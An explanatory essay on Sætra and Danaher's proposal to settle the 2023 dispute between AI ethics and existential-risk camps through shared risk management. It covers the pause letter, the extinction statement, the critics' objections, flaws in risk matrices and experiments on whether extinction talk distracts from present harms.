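# Sætra and Danaher on resolving the conflict between short-term and long-term AI risks

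## The 2023 dispute over AI risk and earlier attempts to settle it

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) is a short commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics* by Henrik Skaug Sætra, then at Østfold University College in Norway, and John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher in Galway. The journal received the manuscript on 28 June 2023 and accepted it on 17 August, during a public dispute over which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention. Sætra and Danaher argue that people worried about present harms and people worried about human extinction would debate more productively if both used ordinary risk management, in which organisations list, rate and respond to the things that could go wrong. They also argue that both sides should judge how serious a risk is separately from the political effects of talking about it. They expect disagreement over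 the probabilities to remain.

### Who fears what

Short-term risks, in this debate, are harms that AI is already causing or will soon cause, such as discrimination by automated systems, loss of privacy and environmental damage. Long-term risks come from more capable future systems, above all the risk that people lose control of them. The most extreme are existential risks. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of these as outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently curtail its potential. The definition covers survival in a permanently ruined condition as well as extinction.

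Researchers who work mainly on short-term risks are usually grouped under AI ethics, and those who work on loss of control and extinction under AI safety. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the stereotype of each camp in order to challenge it. The stereotypical ethics researcher fears that AI will reproduce and amplify prejudice and inequality, attributes the problem to society, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher fears a powerful system whose goals do not match human interests, and considers this a technical problem because complex human objectives are very hard to specify in code.

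The labels "short-term" and "long-term" fit badly, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and a failure of control could do serious harm within a decade. Discrimination by a police force's software is also a safety issue for the people it affects. But Bristow and colleagues find that the two sides do disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make such systems possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if not zero. This disagreement leads to quarrels over money, urgency and even good faith. Sætra and Danaher also call the division into two camps an oversimplification, though their proposal addresses that division.

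The dispute was already years old in 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the long-term worry to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When the early predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and began to see talk of human-level machines as bad for its reputation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the subject in 2014 and drew a backlash. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research complained in 2016 that the hand-wringing distracted from sexism and racism in systems already in use, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

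### The letter and the statement

Two short texts turned this academic disagreement into a public one. One was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found the institute, a non-profit, according to Fortune (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 31,000 people have signed, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

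The letter raises both kinds of worry. Its rhetorical questions range from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and its demands include watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public oversight of the most capable systems. Its first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, though Bender and Gebru both criticized the letter.

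The second text was much narrower. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The press release also described action on present harms as crucial, but the statement people argued about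 did not mention them.

### Five objections

Sætra and Danaher sort the critics' replies into five objections, one of which is that the risks are speculative. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction presented as science and pointed to harms that are "real and here now". The law professor Ryan Calo, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, responded to the May statement that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, the decay of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they did not believe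 it, the reply argued, the danger was hardly as pressing as a pandemic still under way or a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. This argument challenges the claim that the risk is urgent, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the danger is some years off and that the precautions will take just as long.

Another objection is that the warnings divert attention from harms that are certain. The computer scientist Mark Riedl argued that a focus on existential threats implies that "other harms are not happening or are not of ...", and added that research money and attention are limited. *Nature* made the same objection in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection assumes that attention is scarce and that concern for one risk displaces concern for the other. People who take existential risk seriously sometimes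 accept the first assumption. In a 2025 piece, Brookings urged policymakers to understand the existential threat but welcomed their turn away from it at that year's AI summit in Paris, because it considered resources tight and other AI risks more urgent. Whether concern for one risk displaces concern for the other is a separate, empirical question.

Critics also suspected an attempt to obstruct regulation. Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics and policy, called the May statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or pervert the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. She also accused an elite of wanting to build regulatory institutions that would consolidate the status quo. The Conversation carried a related charge, that the leading firms wanted regulation because it would protect them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed government licences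 for trusted developers, and Emad Mostaque, the head of the rival firm Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat". Both charges could be true of a company that wanted to replace rules written by others with rules it had helped to write. The suspicion fits the May statement, which AI chief executives signed, better than the March letter, whose signatories asked for those executives' main projects to stop.

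The remaining two objections are that the warnings keep society from enjoying AI's benefits and that they feed hype. Sætra and Danaher also find the objection about benefits in the *Nature* editorial, which said that talk of existential risk could prevent people from living "in harmony with the technology". The objection about hype is that warning that a product might end the world makes it seem very powerful, which benefits its makers. Scientific American contrasted the "end-of-days hype" around AI firms with wrongful arrests, wage theft by algorithmic management and discrimination in housing and health care.

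These objections address two different questions. Calling the risks speculative is a claim about the risks themselves. The charges of distraction, manoeuvre and hype concern what happens when people talk about extinction, and they could all be correct even if the danger were real. Safety researchers who answer these charges with an argument about superintelligence miss the point, as do critics who treat a company's bad motives as evidence that the danger is imaginary. Much of the 2023 exchange involved these mistakes, which is why Sætra and Danaher want to keep the two questions separate.

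### The complaint from the safety side

Bristow and colleagues record AI safety researchers' complaint that critics dismissed them with words such as "fearmongering", "fetish" and "pseudo-religion" instead of making worked-out arguments. Ethics researchers similarly report that safety researchers dismissed ethics concerns as pet issues or squabbles about status.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the *Nature* editorial in July with *Nature and the Machines*, the most careful version of the safety side's case. Both men have held leading posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They thought it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. Their more serious objection was that the burden of proof lies with those who dismiss the risk, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to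 be before anyone may safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain for the same reason, in order to miss very few heart attacks. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price and Connelly offered that figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk society should accept from AI that threatens the species. *Nature*'s editors would have needed good grounds for putting the risk below some such limit before dismissing it, and Price and Connelly saw no way they could have had them. In October 2023 *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

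The argument shows that dismissing the risk requires evidence, but not that the risk is large, and Price and Connelly say they take no side on that question. The argument also depends on the credibility of the experts who give the warning, since otherwise people would have to take seriously any catastrophe that someone can describe and nobody can rule out. Price and Connelly concede that this is a weakness in the case of AI, because the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had designed the part that failed, whereas AI researchers are warning about a technology that nobody has built yet. They would ignore attacks on the motives of those who warn unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice, and Bryson would presumably answer that they do.

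Some safety researchers did not want long-term risks and present harms to compete for attention. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the existence of doomsday risks was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

### Earlier proposals

Several scholars had tried to reconcile the two sides before 2023. Baum, writing when the factions were called "presentists" and "futurists", proposed dividing researchers instead into those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who pursue it for the good of society. The second group could promote norms, technical research and policies that would improve both present and future AI, while still disagreeing about which effects matter most.

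*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) looked for connections between the issues themselves. Policies, research directions and collaborations formed around today's problems may strongly affect how later problems turn out, so people with long-term worries have reason to care about them. People with short-term worries can use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. Sætra and Danaher cite this paper when they say that earlier research had found common ground. It gives each side a reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't offer a way to choose between them when both want the same grant.

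Vocabulary was the target of Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together four things that can vary separately, each by degrees:

- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI or with much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether the effects are immediate or lie far in the future;
- certainty: how well understood or how speculative the issue is;
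- extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Biased hiring software and human extinction sit at opposite ends of all four dimensions, which makes the division into two camps look natural. But many issues fall elsewhere. An injustice that today's algorithms entrench for generations involves current capabilities and distant impacts, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect it if they sorted themselves into two camps. Treating the four dimensions as one also causes misunderstandings. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Separating the dimensions clears up such confusion. The main disagreement left is whether to work on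 harms that are certain or harms that would be extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may drive the divide. They ask researchers to be open about where they stand on it, but offer no procedure for weighing one against the other.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought that weighing short-term against long-term risks could wait. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties support the same policy for different reasons and leave that disagreement unresolved. Such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks intractable for now. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. In AI policy, Stix and Maas pointed to limits on military uses, measures against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. People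 worried about surveillance today and people worried that a future regime might permanently lock in its values can both support restrictions on tools that let the authorities shape what citizens believe. Cooperating gives both groups more political influence, because legislators may treat a divided field as a set of interest groups.

Stix and Maas, who thank Danaher for comments on their paper, acknowledged three drawbacks of such an agreement. It may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led both parties to a better policy. And if it settles on a vague principle such as "responsible development", it hides the disagreement and achieves nothing. Cooperation of this kind did follow the 2023 dispute. In October of that year, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published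 a joint letter calling for three specific US policies to address both current and future harms. Both organisations were willing to find common ground, so the letter does not show that this approach would win over critics like Bryson.

Sætra and Danaher grant that the search for common ground has merit, and they add a shared method of assessment. Stix and Maas reach cooperation by setting the disagreement aside, while Sætra and Danaher want the two sides to argue it in common terms, by rating every risk for likelihood and impact and placing it on a single grid. A critic who thinks extinction gets too much weight can then state that objection as a claim about weights, and the other side can answer it. This requires more of the participants than a joint policy does. Two people can support a ban on autonomous weapons without learning what the other thinks about superintelligence, but they would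 have to learn each other's views to fill in the same grid.

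## How the authors would assess short-term and long-term risks together

Two people must mean the same thing by "risk" before they can fill in the same grid. Sætra and Danaher use the Institute of Risk Management's definition of risk as "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". The consequence may be welcome or unwelcome, so the definition also covers opportunities. By this definition, human extinction and a biased welfare algorithm are both risks that differ in how probable they are and how much they would matter.

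Assessors then consider four things about each risk, a list that comes from a textbook for risk managers:

- the magnitude of the event, as a harm or a benefit, if it happens;
- the size of its impact on the organisation;
- the likelihood that it happens at or above a benchmark, meaning the level at which the organisation counts it as significant;
- the scope for controlling it better than at present.

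Magnitude and impact are separate because the same flood can ruin a firm with one warehouse and barely affect a firm with ten. The textbook is written for organisations, but Sætra and Danaher draw their grid for society as a whole. This makes impact harder to rate, because a firm can measure damage against its own aims, while people rating an impact on society must first agree whose losses count and how much.

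### Placing the risks

The risk matrix plots likelihood against impact, but not scope for control. Sætra and Danaher rate human extinction caused by runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact. They also consider the environmental effects of data centres highly likely, but with a medium or low impact compared with high-emitting activities such as construction.

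Sætra and Danaher call these placings hypothetical and say that a proper assessment would take extensive analysis and might produce very different results. Their caution is warranted, since they compare bias with extinction but data centres with the building trade, and a real grid would need to measure both risks on the same scale. Experts may also disagree with the placings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that an expert panel gave environmental harm from AI more than a 10% chance of reaching catastrophic scale within five years, even with mitigations.

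The risk of extinction is hard to fit into risk management. Sætra and Danaher quote a textbook warning that existential threats are extremely difficult to evaluate and may be uncontrollable, but they reply that large organisations list unlikely disasters among their risks anyway. In 2021, for example, the US National Intelligence Council named runaway AI as an existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

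Drawing on a 1989 article on existential risk, Sætra and Danaher warn that an assessor can miss a real risk or imagine one that doesn't exist. The Center for AI Safety thinks that people are overlooking a real danger, and its critics think that it has imagined one. Overlooking a real danger could be catastrophic, while exaggerating one could mean spending more on precautions than the danger warrants and losing benefits that AI would have brought.

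Sætra and Danaher suggest that managing risks by their probability can arguably avoid both traps. That seems optimistic, because people can't assign a probability to a risk they haven't noticed, and someone who has imagined a risk can assign it a probability as easily as anyone else. Probabilities help more with a third mistake, treating "unlikely" as "impossible".

### From ratings to responses

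Two principles would then guide how managers respond to the risks. Under the proportionality principle, the effort spent managing a risk should match the level of the risk. Under the alignment principle, managers should consider all the risks together and coordinate their responses (the name does not refer to aligning AI systems with human values). Managers would therefore continue to work against discrimination while putting proportionate effort into long-term risks.

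Sætra and Danaher use the analogy of a company that makes chemicals and emits a lot of carbon. One executive worries about spills, and another worries that the business model has no future. Executives trained in risk management would see merit in both concerns. They would act against spills now and prepare long-term changes to how the company operates.

The analogy shows that an organisation can handle an urgent problem and a distant one together. But these executives share a budget and a board that can settle their arguments, and neither thinks the other's problem is science fiction. The AI dispute lacks these conditions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe alignment as fit with an organisation's objectives, but society has no agreed objectives for its responses to fit.

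A high rating does not commit anyone to drastic action. Risk managers can tolerate a hazard, treat it, transfer it, or terminate the activity that causes it. An AI company could acknowledge the 2023 extinction statement and tolerate the risk for now. It could also treat the risk by changing what it does to reduce the danger, or terminate some of its work, as the letter calling for a pause had asked. Transferring the risk would mean passing it to someone else, which Sætra and Danaher call a nice option for corporations but not for society.

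The list is useful in this dispute because it separates acknowledging a risk from acting on it. A critic can include extinction on the grid and still argue that society should tolerate the risk, which Sætra and Danaher name as one way a debate might end. A company is in a different position from society because, if it tolerates a risk of extinction, it does so on behalf of billions of people who had no part in the decision.

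Society has wider options, including insurance, law, direct government intervention and self-regulation by companies. Self-regulation has historically been less prominent than the other three. With insurance, people accept some risk and pool their money so that no one bears a loss alone. Legal liability compensates victims and deters careless conduct. Governments can intervene directly with bans or orders to change behaviour. Sætra and Danaher trace the charge of regulatory interference to a belief that the big technology companies want above all to avoid law and direct intervention.

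They do not match these options to particular AI risks, but some options suit some risks better than others. Insurance and compensation can work for discrimination or pollution, whose victims can still make a claim, but not for extinction, which would leave no one to claim or pay. Only measures that take effect beforehand can help against extinction, such as bans, penalties for risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, or restraint by the companies themselves. People who distrust the companies will want the government to impose such measures, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to avoid regulation.

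### Grading by area of use

The European Union's AI Act also grades risks, mainly by what people use a system for. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers of use, which are prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk, with the last left largely unregulated. Sætra and Danaher see a benefit in this approach, since AI that controls critical infrastructure needs extra care, but they do not think it is enough.

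Their example of AI in public services and infrastructure suggests why. Discrimination in public services is a short-term and highly probable risk. If water and electricity systems come to rely on AI, people may gradually lose control over them, which is a somewhat longer-term risk. The longest-term risk is that a runaway system destroys humanity, for instance by tampering with the chemicals in the water supply. A single grade for AI in water systems would cover both a gradual loss of control and human extinction.

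Ebers (2024) likewise questions the Act's "pre-defined, closed risk categories". The final version partly addresses this criticism. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is nearly the definition that Sætra and Danaher use. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that the Act also places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code accepts a risk matrix as a format for estimates and gives "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" as an example. It therefore matters in practice whether such matrices rank risks correctly.

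### How a grid can mislead

Risk matrices are often unreliable. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood falls as severity rises. AI risks follow this pattern on Sætra and Danaher's grid, which rates extinction as unlikely but very grave and bias as extremely likely but less grave.

A small example shows how the failure happens. Suppose frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, and splitting both axes at 0.5 makes four cells. Hazards above 0.5 on both axes are rated high, those below 0.5 on both are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. Expected harm is frequency multiplied by severity. Now suppose that frequency = 0.75 − severity, so more severe hazards happen less often.

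| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Middling on both | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| Rare and severe | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The hazard with the low rating has four times the expected harm of the other two. Everywhere on this line, hazards with a low rating have an expected harm above 0.125, and hazards with a medium rating have one below it. Someone who uses the ratings to rank a low-rated hazard against a medium-rated one will therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

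The trouble is partly geometrical. Eight to Late's blog post explaining the proof, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), points out that hazards with the same expected harm lie along a curve, because frequency must halve whenever severity doubles. The cells have straight edges, so the curve runs through cells with different ratings. Cox set three modest conditions for a sensible grid, including that every risk in the top category must be larger than any in the bottom category. A three-by-three grid can meet all three only if every cell in the lowest likelihood row gets the lowest rating. If the assessors put extinction in that row, it would get the same rating as the most trivial unlikely mishap.

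Grids can also underrate frequent, small harms. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the weekly leak would rank as the higher risk because each spill is worse. Yet the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A researcher who studies discrimination could object in the same way to a grid that rates each biased decision as minor without counting their combined harm.

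A matrix of AI risks might still work, because Cox's result depends on how the hazards are spread across the grid, and three hypothetical placings do not establish that. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data by plotting 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequencies ranged from less than one in a million for the virus HTLV to nine in ten for Epstein-Barr virus. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, so the data met Cox's condition.

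The matrix nevertheless ranked the groups correctly, because infections rated moderate had higher calculated risks than those rated low. But the ratings were coarse, and the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. The data also contained few hazards in the middle of the range, where errors were most likely, so Vatanpour and colleagues generated four more from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated moderate with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was still rated low.

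They conclude that a matrix can start a useful discussion but should not make the decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish risk matrices, and it means that Cox's worst case is possible but not typical. It is less reassuring about extinction, because the blood study took its frequencies from health records, and no such records exist for runaway AI destroying a civilisation.

### An AI case in numbers

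Ranking different kinds of harm on one grid also requires a common unit. In its guidance on *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss if assessors can express them all in common terms, such as money. This is hard to do for AI risks because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, harms such as discrimination are difficult to capture in clear estimates, and loss of control has no relevant historical data. The following invented case counts only deaths, so it is easier than the real comparison.

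Suppose one AI harm is certain to kill 10,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected deaths from the second are 80 million, 8,000 times as many as from the first. If the chance of extinction is instead one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000 and the certain harm becomes the larger risk. The expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is one in 800,000.

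A typical matrix cannot show which side of that line an estimate falls on. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example with five bands on each axis. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1%, and the highest severity band begins at a single death. Multiplying the band numbers gives the certain harm a score of 25. Extinction scores 5 whether its probability is 0.9% (72 million expected deaths) or one in a million. A less than 1% chance of killing one person would also score 5.

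Safety researchers and their critics disagree about the probability of extinction, but both could accept a grid that rates it "low likelihood, very high impact" without settling that disagreement. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that people attach very different meanings to words for likelihood and treat probabilities up to about 5% as if they were zero. A reader may therefore take "low likelihood" to mean that extinction will not happen.

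If effort were proportional to expected deaths, a 1% chance of extinction would justify spending 8,000 times as much on preventing it as on the certain harm, while a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending somewhat less on extinction than on the certain harm. Proportionality therefore supports the balanced programme that Sætra and Danaher have in mind only for some values of the disputed probability.

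Scope for control, which is on their list but has no axis, can change the answer again. Suppose the same money could either halve the certain harm, saving 5,000 lives, or cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its size. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the second option saves 80,000 expected lives and is the better use of the money. If the chance is one in 10,000, it saves only 800, so the money should go to the certain harm, even though extinction is still by far the larger risk. This is why Cox warns against allocating resources by a matrix's categories.

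One fix is to make each likelihood band ten times as wide as the one below it. Vatanpour and colleagues used such a scale, and it would put 1% and one in a million four bands apart. Assessors would then have to choose a band, which would expose their disagreement. They would also have to specify the event they were rating, since *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the values of key parameters.

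Sætra and Danaher's grid is most useful for showing where people disagree. If a safety researcher puts the probability of extinction at 1% and a critic puts it at one in a million, they can see that their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 and ask each other for evidence. A critic who accepts 1% but still puts present harms first must have another reason. They may think that little can be done about extinction, that expected deaths are the wrong measure, or that putting numbers on such a risk is already a political act.

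## Whether the assessment of risk can be separated from its politics

Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to distinguish the evaluation of a particular risk from the political effects of debating risks as if anyone could evaluate them objectively and one at a time. For example, the probability that a runaway system kills everyone is a separate question from whether an AI company gains influence when ministers discuss that probability. This is their answer to people who think that estimating the probability of extinction is already a political act.

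The objection comes from the sociology of the "risk society". The term, linked to Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, describes a society preoccupied with hazards that its own technology creates. Sætra and Danaher, drawing on a 2007 review by Ekberg, report that some people see risk as socially constructed and reject the idea of a "real", objective risk. On this view, choosing to study certain risks favours certain perspectives and positions, and may lend credibility to a future that others do not want. Those who hold this view would therefore rather ask who is talking about a risk, and what effect that talk has, than start estimating probabilities.

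Accepting this view in full is awkward for critics of extinction talk, because they insist that wrongful arrests and biased decisions are real in a way that runaway AI is not. They need only the more modest claim that choosing which risks to focus on is political. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, made that claim about the 2023 letter calling for a pause. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a journal's special issue making the more general claim that shaping discourse about the AI industry is a form of power.

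Sætra and Danaher blur their distinction in one place, where they connect it to the difference between actual and perceived risk and note that perceptions vary with gender, ethnicity, age and education. Mitchell's complaint is about who sets the agenda, so correcting her perception of the risk would not answer it. Sætra and Danaher also call the evaluation "objective", but the people they want to persuade reject that word. Their proposal could rely on a weaker requirement, that the evaluation state its evidence openly enough for an opponent to check it.

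### Making the case for present harms

A critic could use the framework to argue that safety researchers overweight existential risks, and that this is harmful because scientific, public and regulatory attention is scarce. Sætra and Danaher add that, if attention is scarce, it might be morally right to suppress certain approaches. Safety researchers could dispute both that attention is scarce and that they overweight existential risks.

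Sætra and Danaher see several ways such a debate could end. The participants might tolerate the risk of extinction, find that regulators have more attention to spare than the critic feared, or work out whether there are enough resources to manage both sets of risks. Without settling the argument, they might also form a strategic alliance to pass regulation covering both while a political opportunity lasts.

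### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

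Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three main measures across the experiments: how capable AI is of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about them, raising the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

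If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower the ratings of immediate risks. The table gives the changes. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
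| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction critics would expect. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this result, but it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement rather than one in each category. The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little strong for a study that found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming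 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The third study also found that people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This differs sharply from Sætra and Danaher's grid, which puts extinction far above discrimination for impact. If the grid used the public's ratings, extinction might rank below discrimination when likelihood and impact are combined.

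Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot support the conclusion of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on their study, that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A survey respondent can raise both ratings at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't give the same dollar to two applicants, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Critics such as Riedl were concerned with research money and the attention of people in power, but the experiments measured neither funding nor legislators' time. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage.

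Evidence about policy and money is weaker because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rely partly on indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023. Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Grunewald thought this natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits give more time to global warming than to habitat loss. These indicators are evidence that interest in present harms didn't collapse, but they don't rule out that it would have grown faster without the statement.

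Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, companies frame the debate around future risks, and legislative proposals target future systems. A further premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

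Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both the investment and the growing fear to ChatGPT. Executives were prominent in policy discussions, but they usually are, and tobacco and energy companies used their prominence to play down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

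They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", while allowing that some distraction may occur. That is a fair judgement of the critics' evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The paper is also not fully independent of the evidence or the dispute, because it relies on Grunewald's indicators, and its co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, the critics Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) report that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about existential risk had money and access. To show that this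 distracted from present harms, Loi and colleagues would also need a case in which work on those harms lost a grant or a hearing as a result.

### The critics who would refuse

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics will think the framework concedes too much. They don't claim to speak for the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru or the philosopher Émile Torres, but suspect that these three would not sit down to agree on a risk matrix. Bender had written that people focused on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and had called the existential-risk group powerful latecomers who ignored years of work by AI's critics.

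Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave fuller reasons in Scientific American in early 2024. They argued that AI companies publish research that outsiders cannot reproduce, using tests that don't measure what they are supposed to, and that people who fear runaway AI then cite it. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data but would not let anyone see the data. Bender and Hanna concluded that such reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also claimed that language models could not reason, though later models have weakened that claim. Much of their argument is about evidence, and Bender could make that part of it in a risk assessment if she were willing to join one.

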